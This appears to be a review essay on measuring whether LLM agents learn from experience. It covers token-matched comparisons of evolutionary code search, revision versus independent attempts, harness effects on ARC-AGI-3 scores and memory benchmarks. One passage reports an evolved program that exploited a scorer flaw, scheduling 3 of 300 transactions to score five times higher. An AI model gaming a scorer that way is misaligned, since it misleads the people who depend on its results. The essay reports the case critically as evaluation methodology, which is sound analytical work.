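Giving both methods the same number of attempts is not a fair comparison if one uses more tokens per attempt. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) found that each new program in its evolutionary runs took between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, because the prompt included earlier programs and the search needed retries and extra calls. A program sampled independently, from the task description alone, took 4,000 to 6,000. Comparing equal numbers of programs therefore gave evolution about six times as many tokens on average.

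They then compared evolution with sampling at the same token budget, using three evolutionary methods on each of five tasks. Evolution finished at most 5% ahead in 11 of the 15 combinations and slightly behind in one. In the other three, it won by 23% to 28%. Those were all on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. Editing a good arrangement kept improving the result there, whereas on the other tasks a fresh attempt was almost as good. Evolution's advantage may be greater at larger budgets, because it was still improving when the budget ran out and sampling had nearly levelled off.

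The largest apparent win for evolution came from a flaw in the scorer. In a database transaction scheduling task, the best evolved program scored about five times as high as independent sampling, but it scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. When Oved and colleagues required complete schedules, the advantage fell to 2%. Long searches are especially likely to find such flaws because they try many programs and keep whatever scores highest.

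Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, set the budget in money instead, at $20 per method for each of nine mathematical problems. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, a more complex evolutionary system, on four of the nine. A simple sequential method, which shows the model a random selection of its earlier working programs, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. On the Heilbronn problem, both methods that built on earlier programs beat independent sampling, as in the other experiment. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so the exact number of wins is uncertain.

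They also found that help from people could matter more than the search method. On a circle-packing problem, ShinkaEvolve reached the best known result in all three runs when its prompt included expert hints, but in only one of three without them. On another problem, reformulating the question improved the result by more than any search method had, and all three methods found the same improved answer. An agent that receives better hints than its control may therefore appear to have learned something that a person supplied.

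*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) compares ways of generating programs that divide a mobile network's capacity. With 64 programs per run, evolution kept improving, while independent prompting gained little after the first few. The methods had equal budgets in programs but not in tokens, so evolution may have used much more computation. But if independent prompting had really levelled off, giving it more samples would not have closed the gap.

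### When revising an answer beats starting again

Much seems to depend on whether the agent gets reliable feedback from outside. The agent-like methods in *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) got none. Mirzaei tested seven methods on mathematics questions with small models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The methods included Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, and a forced version of Reflexion, in which it reflects on its answer and tries again. As a control, Mirzaei asked the model the same question several times, using the same number of generated tokens in total, and took the most common answer.

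In 36 comparisons with the control, no method did reliably better, and in ten the method did reliably worse. With the largest model, Self-Refine and forced Reflexion scored 3.6 to 10.1 percentage points below the control. In the original version of Reflexion, the model decides whether to retry, and the smallest model never did because it judged all its answers correct. An evaluator who looked only at the score might have attributed it to reflection, even though no reflection took place.

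The experiment also shows why both sides of a comparison need the same rule for selecting an answer. Otherwise, a method can look worse at producing answers when it is only worse at choosing among them. The smallest model produced eight answers to each question and then chose one. Taking the most common of the eight instead raised accuracy by 8.0 points on one set of questions and 11.3 on the other. With the largest model, the differences were 2.0 and 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

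*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar advantage for independent attempts on competition mathematics. They did better than the same number of solutions produced by repeatedly asking a model to answer again. Asking the model to find problems in its answer and improve it did worse still.

Stronger agents with outside feedback can do better by revising. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave three models five attempts at each of 89 command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark. They compared three methods. In the first, the attempts were independent. In the second, each attempt after the first began with a summary of the previous one. In the third, called harness evolution, the agent revised its own harness between attempts. The table shows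 the average percentage of tasks solved without and with access to the tests that score each task.

| Method | Without tests | With tests, best of five |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Revising the previous attempt | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 79.0 |

Without the tests, independent attempts did better than revision. With them, the revising agent knew whether its last attempt had failed, and revision did better with all three models. This is one of the clearest results in favour of learning, since both methods had five attempts and a task counted as solved if any attempt passed. The budgets were not quite equal, because the revising agent also received summaries that took extra tokens to write. The result without tests is less clear, because the model chose the best of its independent attempts, while the revising agent had to submit its last one.

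Solving a problem by revision doesn't show that the agent will do better on the next problem. Wang and colleagues evolved a harness on 45 tasks, chose the best version using 10 others, and tested it on 34 new ones. The chosen version improved on the tasks it was evolved on, but it solved 63.2% of the new ones, the same as the original harness.

Harness evolution was more successful in unfamiliar games with detailed feedback. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 when it kept revising its play with a fixed harness, and 77.5 when it could also write itself notes, skills and tools. Both agents had a limit of 2,000 actions per game. The experiment didn't include independent attempts, so it doesn't show how much either approach gained over starting again.

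### A simulated company without a control

Some long tests lack a control condition in which the agent is prevented from learning. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), an agent runs a simulated company for a year, starting with $200,000. It chooses contracts, assigns eight employees and has to meet a growing payroll. After the agent accepts a contract, about a third of the clients increase the work to at least three times the stated amount, which makes the deadline almost impossible to meet. The agent can see only its last 20 turns, but it can keep notes in a scratchpad for the whole year.

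Twelve models each ran the company three times. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $1.27 million and GLM-5 with $1.21 million, while seven models finished with less than they started with. He et al. found that scratchpad use was the strongest predictor of success. Opus rewrote its notes about 34 times per run and usually identified the bad clients by turn 25.

This correlation does not show that the notes caused the profits, because a more capable model may both plan better and write more notes. There are also exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to its scratchpad more often than GLM-5 (4.6 times per 100 turns versus 2.7) but finished with an average of only $103,000. In one run, it wrote down a rule to take one task at a time, then accepted four on the next turn.

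Rising profits are not clear evidence of learning either, because a company can earn more each month with an unchanged strategy. Completed contracts make employees more productive and build clients' trust, which can halve the work their later contracts require. The benchmark's simple baseline always takes the best-paid contract and assigns every employee to it. An agent that beats this baseline might have learned from experience or might have planned better from the first day.

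The agents' choice of clients is more informative. The simulation never reveals which clients are bad, and bad clients pay well, so an agent has to identify them from results. Bad clients make up 32% of the market, but the three most successful models accepted their contracts far less often than that. This strongly suggests that the models adapted during the run, and comparing their choices early and late in the year would test this directly. The comparison still wouldn't show how much of the profit came from notes, because the agent can also look up each client's record of successes and failures.

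He and colleagues varied how many recent turns the agent could see. Three of the four models they tested did best with 30 turns and one did best with 20, but all of them had the scratchpad. Comparing these runs with one without the scratchpad would measure what the notes contribute. Two agents could also take over copies of the same company halfway through the year, one with the notes and one without, as in the control that Cheng and colleagues proposed for their vending-machine business.

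*CEO-Bench* (2026) extends this kind of test to 500 days and combines adaptation with planning, information gathering and coordination. A single result reflects all these abilities, so the benchmark would need similar controls to show how much an agent had learned.

### Reports from deployed agents

Companies that use agents have reported much larger effects from memory. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the technology company Rakuten had 97% fewer first-pass errors at 27% lower cost after its agents began to keep lessons between sessions, and Wisedocs verified documents 30% faster with agents that remembered common problems. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes dreaming, a later feature that reviews past sessions and reorganises the agent's memory. The legal AI company Harvey reported that completion rates in its tests rose about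 sixfold with dreaming.

These reports are useful evidence about practice because they concern work the companies need done, including repeated tasks where remembering a file-format problem or a past correction could plausibly save a lot of effort. They also suggest that customers found the whole system worth using. Few benchmarks offer such evidence.

But the reports do not describe a comparison group, so they cannot show how much of the improvement came from memory. A company that adds memory may also change its model, instructions or tools. Its staff may learn to write better requests, and its later tasks may be easier. Any of these could have reduced Rakuten's errors, even if its agents' memory also helped.

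The size of the effects is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Inside Rakuten's plan to turn every employee into a builder*, an interview with a Rakuten manager, reports the 97% figure as a reduction in initial critical errors during a pilot. It doesn't give the number of tasks or errors, and a fall from 100 errors to 3 would be much stronger evidence than a fall from 33 to 1. Harvey's sixfold increase implies that its agents originally completed at most about 17% of the test tasks, since the new rate cannot exceed 100%. Memory may have fixed a few recurring faults that had blocked most of the work. That would be valuable to Harvey, but it would be weak evidence that memory helps agents that already work well.

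Companies also tend to publish their customers' best results, which creates a selection effect. If 50 customers try a feature that has no average effect, some will still see errors fall by chance.

A customer could measure the effect of memory by running two versions of the same agent, one with memory and one without, over the same weeks and randomly assigning new tasks between them. Both would use the same model, instructions and tools, and reviewers would grade the work without knowing which version produced it. The customer would also need to keep the version without memory from reading the other's notes in shared folders or old messages.

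## The same model in different harnesses

A harness controls what an agent keeps from one step to the next, so a better harness can make a model look like a better learner. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in one harness and 98.6% in another, with the same games and reasoning setting.

### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 as an interactive successor to his grid puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 turn-based games, each with several levels. The agent sees a 64×64 grid of coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. It isn't told the rules or the goal, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so it has to experiment. The first level is easy, but later levels combine mechanics from earlier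 ones, so an agent does better if it remembers what it learned.

Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation considered a game only if at least two of them completed it. For each level, the human baseline h is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. An agent that completes the level in a actions scores

(h/a)²,

with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Only moves in the game count, so the agent can think and write notes for free.

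Later levels carry more weight. In a five-level game, level 1 counts for 1/15 of the score and level 5 for 5/15. An agent that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. If it takes twice as many actions as the baseline on each of those three levels, it scores 10%.

A typical person scores well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The average is below 100% because the baseline leaves out people who never completed the level, and because squaring lowers slow players' scores more than the cap lets fast players raise theirs.

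### What the two harnesses keep

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model has to decide what to preserve in visible notes. Astra developed its own shorthand for these notes. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which is an ordered list of changes to two parts of a mechanism.

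The Provider Adapter harness uses the context-management features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it carries the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long histories. ARC Prize cannot read this reasoning, so it cannot check what information the reasoning contains.

OpenAI had argued for these settings in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 13.3% on the public games. It found that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, Sol's score rose to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

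### Astra's results at six reasoning settings

ARC Prize ran Astra on the 55 semi-private games it uses to test commercial models. The reasoning setting controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Difference (points) | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,098 | $17,332 |
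| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,791 | $23,457 |

At every reasoning setting, Astra scored much higher in the Provider Adapter than in the Standard harness and cost at least a third less. With reasoning set to none in the Provider Adapter, it scored 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

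The size of the harness effect depends on the reasoning setting, which statisticians call an interaction. Switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter added 35.9 points at maximum effort but 80.5 at low effort, a difference of 44.6 points. Similarly, raising effort from low to maximum added 45.2 points in the Standard harness but only 0.6 in the Provider Adapter. Researchers who report the effect of the harness therefore need to state the reasoning setting, and vice versa.

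Some of this interaction comes from the ceiling on the score. At maximum effort, the Standard harness left only 37.3 points to gain, so no other harness could have added 80.5. The Provider Adapter recovered 96% of the points the Standard harness missed at maximum effort and 98% at low effort, so the interaction almost disappears when gains are measured as a share of the missing points. Testing Astra on harder games, where it scores well below 100% in both harnesses, would show whether more reasoning still helps once the harness preserves the model's earlier work.

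The smaller differences in the table are less certain because ARC Prize uses a single run for each score. In the Standard harness, for example, Astra did better with no reasoning than with low reasoning. This could be partly chance. Astra may also have written more of its thinking in its visible replies when it had no hidden reasoning, and so kept more of it.

### Why the comparison has no single cause

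The Provider Adapter makes at least two changes at once, preserving hidden reasoning and compacting the history. OpenAI's 25-point improvement for Sol also comes from making both changes together. To find out what each contributes, researchers would also have to run one version that only preserves the reasoning and another that only compacts the history.

With reasoning set to none, the Provider Adapter still added 61.5 points. If Astra produced no hidden reasoning at that setting, the harness had none to preserve, so most of the gain would have to come from how the harness handled the visible history. Preserved reasoning could still matter more at the higher settings.

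The comparison also doesn't show how much of the improvement was adaptation. A better record of its work might help an agent remember a rule from two levels earlier, or just keep track of a plan it is halfway through. Wiping the agent's memory at the start of each level, but not during it, would help separate the two.

Comparisons between models are similarly misleading when the models run in different harnesses. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed 99.9% for Astra beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and mentioned in a footnote that Astra had used OpenAI's harness. TNW repeated the comparison in its coverage, then pointed out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

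At maximum effort in the Standard harness, replacing Sol with the newer Astra raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%, a gain of 54.9 points. Moving Astra to the Provider Adapter then added another 35.9 points. The split depends on the order of these changes, because moving Sol to the Provider Adapter first might have added a different amount, and the rest of the total gain would have been attributed to the model.

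### A common harness or the provider's own

The main argument for a minimal common harness is that a benchmark score should reflect the model, not the skill of the people who built software around it. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes an experiment with a harness from Duke University, whose developers had worked with three of the public games. The harness raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one other game, but on another the score was 0.0% with or without the harness.

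ARC Prize concluded that gains from a specially built harness do not carry over to unseen games. But neither of the two games in its example was among the three the developers had targeted, so the example is better evidence that a harness can help much more on some games than on others. At launch, ARC Prize planned to keep specially built harnesses off its official leaderboard and give every model the same short prompt.

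However, a common harness is not necessarily neutral. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and Codex, so the Standard harness removes reasoning they normally rely on. A model that depends more on visible notes would lose less. The compaction threshold in EBR-bench is not neutral either, since lowering it helped GPT-5.5 and hurt Claude Fable 5. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but researchers can check its argument by running both versions of the harness, as ARC Prize did.

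A provider's own harness is a better guide to what customers will get, although products change quickly. When OpenAI launched Astra, it also added an experimental feature to Codex that lets the model keep notes and search its earlier context windows, and it planned to make this the default within weeks. Results with ordinary compaction may therefore not apply to the later product. Using each provider's own harness also makes models harder to compare, because a weaker model in a better harness can outscore a stronger one.

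ARC Prize now reports both results, with separate labels, because they measure different things. The Standard harness shows how models compare with the same interface, and ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the context management its provider designed for it. A company choosing a product would mostly want the Provider Adapter result, while a researcher comparing how well models keep useful notes would want the Standard result.

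### When the agent can write code

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. Astra built a new set of tools for each game. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added the rules of combat, modelled the patrols and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened.

The people who set the human baseline could not run code and had no scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The scoring rule increases the agent's advantage because the action count leaves out solution search. Once the agent has written an accurate simulation of a game, it can try thousands of moves there without using an action, then play only the sequence that worked. The other two harnesses also differ from the human test because they preserve text for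 the model, but they do not let it run a simulation.

Other developers have had similar success with code. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness called Schema, in which the model writes a game's rules as a program, tests the program against past moves and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.3% in the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings.

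That comparison somewhat favours Schema. When a game's score was below 80 at Sol's second-highest reasoning setting, Zeng and colleagues reran the game at the highest setting and kept the better result. Developers can also study the public games while they build a harness, which is why ARC Prize keeps scores on them off its official leaderboard.

Schema scored 98.98% using Claude Opus 4.8, with Claude Fable 5 for the reruns. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reported 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with basic shell and file tools. With code tools, models from different companies all score close to the maximum, so it is hard to tell from the scores which one learns better. Scores with native harnesses are reaching the maximum too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a provider adapter.

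### Models in their makers' frameworks

Ceiling effects matter less in an earlier experiment, where no score exceeded 72%. In *AgencyBench*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested six models in three harnesses: their own, Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK and OpenAI's Agents SDK. They used ten scenarios, each with up to five tasks of increasing difficulty. In one scenario from the benchmark, the agent builds a board game and adds features step by step. After a failed attempt, a simulated user tells the agent which requirements it missed.

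| Model | Researchers' harness | Claude Agent SDK | OpenAI Agents SDK |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 44.6 | 37.7 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 45.8 | 54.4 | 43.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 33.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 |

The choice of harness changes which model appears best. GPT-5.2 leads Opus by 6.6 points in the researchers' harness and by 11.6 in OpenAI's, but Opus leads by 17.8 in Anthropic's.

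Li and colleagues conclude that proprietary models do best in their makers' own frameworks. The test included the makers' frameworks for two models, which averaged 65.0 in their own makers' frameworks and 50.3 in each other's. Both averages include each model and each framework once, so any general advantage of one model or framework cancels out.

The evidence comes almost entirely from Opus, though. GPT-5.2 gained only 1.3 points in OpenAI's framework compared with the researchers' harness. That gain is too small to interpret, because a different result on just one of the ten scenarios could move the average by several points. Gemini did not run in a Google framework.

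A company's framework can also give other companies' models an advantage. MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6 both did best in Anthropic's framework. Li and colleagues suggest that its prompts suit these models, or that their developers trained them to work with it. Kimi K2 Thinking did best in the researchers' harness, so no framework was best for every model.

*AgencyBench* has no reset control, so it shows that the harness affects performance but not whether it affects learning. A model may do better in one framework just because the tools are familiar, which would raise its score on the first task as much as on the fifth.

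### Larger comparisons and tests of memory

Runta, a company whose platform runs agents, has since made larger comparisons on software tasks. Its *FrontierHarness Eval* ran Kimi K3 in 12 configurations of nine harnesses. Pass rates ranged from 50.0% to 66.7%, and the median cost per task ranged from $1.05 to $18.34. Each configuration had 30 trials, so the best passed 20 tasks and the worst passed 15. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for this 16.7-point difference in pass rate would be about ±25 percentage points. The cost difference is much larger and harder to attribute to chance.

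The next edition, Runta's *Introducing FrontierHarness Eval v1.1*, published in November 2026, expanded the test to five models. Its 27,280 runs covered 22 harnesses and 62 tasks, with four attempts at each combination of model, harness and task. A different harness offered the best value with each model. For each model, the most expensive harness cost between 1.8 and 5.0 times as much per task as the cheapest. A team that switches models may therefore need to choose its harness again.

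In the first edition, every trial began from the same fresh state, so the results cover cost and initial skill but not adaptation. SCLATE comes closer to testing adaptation, because it ran each harness with and without memory. Ke and colleagues found that adding tools can make an agent fail tasks it used to solve, so results from any of these tests apply only to the version of the harness tested.

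In October 2026, Letta, which sells memory software for agents, tested memory in five harnesses. The headline of ClawBeat's *Five AI agent harnesses took the same memory test* (2026) described the results as not "even close". Letta has a commercial interest in such a result. Its harness, Letta Code, keeps the same agent across sessions, and Letta (2025) advertised it as performing about as well as Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI on those providers' own models. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 20.5 points that Opus gained in Anthropic's framework, although the tasks and harnesses were different.

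A company that designs a memory test may unintentionally choose tasks that suit its own way of storing information. Large differences in recall would not show that the winning harness makes an agent better at later work, just as persistent memory alone did not help the three as-shipped harnesses in Continual-ARC. An independent group could check Letta's result by running one model in all five harnesses, with and without stored memories, on tasks that Letta did not choose.

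## Removing and replacing parts of memory

Comparing an agent with and without its memory shows whether the memory helps, but not why. Before a lesson can improve later work, the agent has to write it down, keep it intact when it reorganizes its notes, retrieve it at the right time and use it. Researchers can test each step by replacing what the agent normally receives at that step and measuring how the score changes.

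### Following one lesson through four steps

Suppose an agent working on the database in Continual Learning Bench learns from a wrong answer that electronics prices are in cents, while other prices are in dollars. It can lose this lesson in four ways:

1. **Writing:** It records that its answer was wrong, but not why.
2. **Reorganizing:** It shortens a correct note to "prices are in cents", which is false for office products.
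3. **Retrieving:** The next question is about headphones, and a search for "headphones" does not find a note about electronics.
4. **Using:** It reads the correct note but forgets to divide by 100.

Any of the four failures can produce a wrong price, so the score alone is not enough to identify which one occurred. The table lists a substitution for each step and what a change in score would suggest.

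| Step | Substitution | Score rises | Score stays the same | Score falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Expert-written notes replace the agent's own | The agent's notes left out or misstated something useful | Its notes were good enough, or it cannot find or use better ones | The expert's notes suit the agent less well |
| Reorganizing | Raw logs replace summaries | The summaries lost or distorted something | The summaries kept what mattered, or the agent used neither | The summaries made the lessons easier to find or apply |
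| Retrieving | The harness puts the right note in the context | The agent had the note but was not finding it | The agent already found it, or cannot use it | The note is misleading |
| Using | Irrelevant notes of equal length replace the right note | The right note was doing harm | The agent gains nothing from the note's content | The agent uses the content |

Replacing an agent's notes with an expert's is a fair test of how well the agent writes notes only if the expert uses nothing beyond the agent's own experience. Epoch AI's strategy guide for EBR-bench contained ideas the agents had not discovered, so it did not meet this condition.

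Irrelevant notes serve as a placebo because extra text can affect an agent regardless of what the text is about. Suppose an agent scores 50% without notes, 55% with the right note and 45% with an irrelevant note of the same length. The extra text lowers the score by 5 points and the right note's content raises it by 10, so comparing the right note only with no notes would show a gain of just 5.

A single substitution can also miss a fault. If an agent writes poor notes and never opens them, better notes alone will not raise its score. Researchers can avoid this by testing the steps in reverse order. They put a correct note in the context to see whether the agent can use it, then let the agent find that note itself, and finally let it write its own. Retrieval was a problem in Continual-ARC, where GLM had saved rules for every task but the harness often failed to display the one it needed.

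### Measuring the loss at each step

*AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these steps in BabyAI, a simulated grid world. A program generates the world, so it can identify exactly which turns in an agent's log contain the answer to a question. The researchers first gave a model those turns, then each memory system's stored version of them, and finally whatever the system retrieved by itself.

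| Memory system | Exact turns from the log | Stored version of those turns | System's own retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG2 | 46% | 37% | 21% |
| Mem1 | 46% | 29% | 20% |
| A-Mem | 46% | 29% | 24% |
| MemoryBank | 46% | 27% | 26% |

HippoRAG2 lost 9 points in storing the information and another 16 in retrieving it, so better retrieval would help it most. MemoryBank lost 19 points in storage and only 1 in retrieval, so better retrieval would barely help it.

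Zhao and colleagues conclude that the design of the memory system limits performance more than the model does. Across their tests, replacing an 8-billion-parameter model with a 32-billion-parameter one raised scores by an average of only 3.8 points, while scores with different memory systems differed by up to 45 points. But in BabyAI, the model answered only 46% of the questions correctly even when given the exact evidence. Better storage or retrieval could not have fixed the remaining errors, because the model already had the information and failed to use it correctly.

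### Testing memory with questions

Most of AMA-Bench is 2,496 questions that people wrote about logs of agents doing six kinds of work, including web browsing, programming and database queries. Some questions are about what happened at a certain point, and others are about why an action was possible or how the environment had changed. The memory system processes the whole log once, and the model then answers each question separately.

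Qwen3-32B answered 51.8% of questions correctly when given the log directly. It scored 46.1% with the best existing memory system and 21.0% with Mem0. With AMA-Agent, a new system from the same researchers that links events by cause and adds search tools, it scored 57.2%. Zhao and colleagues report that AMA-Agent beat the strongest existing memory system by about 11 points, but it beat reading the log directly by 5.4 points. AMA-Agent scored 43% without the causal links and 44% without the search tools, both worse than reading the log directly.

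On a second set of 1,200 computer-generated questions, direct reading became much less accurate when the log exceeded 32,000 tokens, while AMA-Agent remained accurate on logs of up to 128,000 tokens.

*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2026) introduced MemoryAgentBench, which tests a wider range of abilities. An agent receives between 103,000 and 1.44 million tokens in pieces, then answers questions about them. The 2,071 questions cover finding facts, learning from examples, understanding a whole text and replacing outdated facts. The table shows average scores with GPT-4o-mini.

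| Memory | Finding facts | Learning from examples | Understanding the whole | Replacing outdated facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most recent 128,000 tokens | 49.2 | 48.6 | 46.2 | 25.0 |
| BM25 (keyword search) | 60.5 | 44.5 | 35.6 | 25.5 |
| HippoRAG-v2 | 65.1 | 35.8 | 36.2 | 29.5 |
| MemGPT | 34.3 | 40.8 | 22.4 | 15.5 |
| Mem0 | 32.6 | 21.2 | 20.7 | 10.0 |

Search helped most when the answer was in one or a few passages, while keeping recent text in context worked better when the agent had to learn a pattern or follow a whole story. The paper says most of the 12 retrieval systems beat the plain model at finding facts, but its results show this for only 5. The plain model was also at a disadvantage because the fact-finding texts were longer than its context window, so it had to drop the oldest parts.

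The hardest questions required combining several facts after some had changed, and no system in the main comparison got more than 28% of them right. A reasoning model, o4-mini, scored 80% on such questions when the text was 6,000 tokens long but 14% at 32,000, so the questions were answerable and length was a large part of the difficulty. The newest model in the main comparison was GPT-5-mini, so these scores are a poor guide to current models. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a survey of 435 papers that found less work on governing or discarding information than on accumulating and retrieving it.

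### Do good answers predict better action?

As with LoCoMo, correct answers about the past don't necessarily lead to better work, so Zhao and colleagues tested how closely the two are related. They connected six memory systems, including direct reading of the log, to the same Qwen3-32B agent. They compared each system's accuracy on questions with the agent's success in TextWorld, a set of text adventures, and Spider2, a set of database tasks. The correlation was 0.96 in TextWorld and 0.98 in Spider2.

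This is good evidence that such questions can identify poor memory systems with few resources. But with only six systems, the usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.96 runs from about 0.67 to almost 1. A large improvement in answering questions may also lead to a much smaller improvement in completing tasks. On Spider2, AMA-Agent answered 57.4% of the questions correctly and Mem0 answered 12.9%, but the agent completed only 26.2% of the tasks with AMA-Agent and 15.6% with Mem0.

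The experiment was also about memory of earlier steps in the same task. Remembering which door is locked helps an agent finish an adventure, but a lesson from an earlier adventure helps only if the agent recognises that it applies. In YC-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke a rule it had just written for itself, though it might well have answered a question about the rule correctly.

Researchers could test this link directly by making two copies of an agent just before it answers a database question. They would ask one copy what unit electronics prices are in, and have the other calculate a price without a reminder. If the first copy usually knows the unit but the second often gets the price wrong, the agent remembers the lesson but fails to apply it.

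### Memory gain with the model held fixed

*MemGym* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how memory affects an agent's actions by separating the memory module, which decides what part of the history the model sees, from the model that chooses actions. The memory gain is the difference in score when the same model does the same tasks with and without the module. In these experiments, the module began compressing the history after 100 messages or 32,000 tokens, whichever came first.

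| Tasks | Model | Memory | Success without | Success with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (SWE-Gym) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Summary | 42.8% | 42.8% |
| Programming (SWE-Gym) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Summary | 44.0% | 43.0% |
| Programming (SWE-Gym) | GPT-OSS-120B | Summary | 22.3% | 19.1% |
| Customer service (τ²-bench) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Summary | 50.0% | 58.7% |
| Customer service (τ²-bench) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Structured summary | 57.6% | 60.1% |
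| Web applications (WebArena-Infinity) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Summary | 34.3% | 35.0% |
| Web applications (WebArena-Infinity) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Structured summary | 34.3% | 38.6% |

Xu and colleagues found that memory did not help with programming, where an agent can reread the files. It helped more with customer service and web tasks, where an agent may have no other record of what a user asked for or which items it has already handled. They conclude that memory helps more when lost information is hard to recover.

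The size of the gains is less certain. On the same 288 customer-service tasks, Haiku without memory scored 50.0% in one comparison and 57.6% in the other. That 7.6-point difference is almost as large as the biggest gain, 8.7 points. The structured summary produced the higher final score but the smaller gain, so the baselines largely determine which kind of memory looks better. On the web tasks, the 4.3-point gain is 6 more successes out of 140.

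Holding the model fixed prevents a stronger model from making its memory look better, but it does not completely isolate memory from reasoning and tool use. A different summary can lead the agent to different actions, which then produce different observations. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the gain therefore does not come from a clean ablation. The gain also measures memory only within one task, so it doesn't show whether an agent improves from one task to the next.

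Two sets of questions give tighter control because an agent should be able to answer them only from memory. The research set replaces real names and numbers with invented ones, because leading models had scored between 70% and 85% from what they learned in training. Models were also tested with no memory and with only irrelevant material, which works much like a placebo, to see whether they could still answer.

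Some questions in the research set require linking several facts. On questions with three facts, keyword search scored 0.808 and A-Mem, which updates the links between its notes, scored 0.709. On questions with five or six, A-Mem scored 0.518 and keyword search scored 0.425. The questions with five or six facts are a better test of memory, because an agent without memory scored only 0.009 on them, compared with 0.330 on the three-fact questions.

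### Anthropic's experiments with notes and dreaming

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (November 2026) examines memory that persists between sessions. Much of it concerns dreaming, a feature that reviews past sessions and that Harvey also tested. Anthropic sells this feature, so the paper's results are tentative until others check them.

*에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기* (Park, 2026) reports an experiment on the database task from Continual Learning Bench. Each question began a new session, and only a folder of notes carried over. After answering, the agent saw the correct answer and could update its notes. Memory raised the average reward from 0.655 to 0.838 for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 0.644 to 0.833 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, about 53% of the possible improvement for each model.

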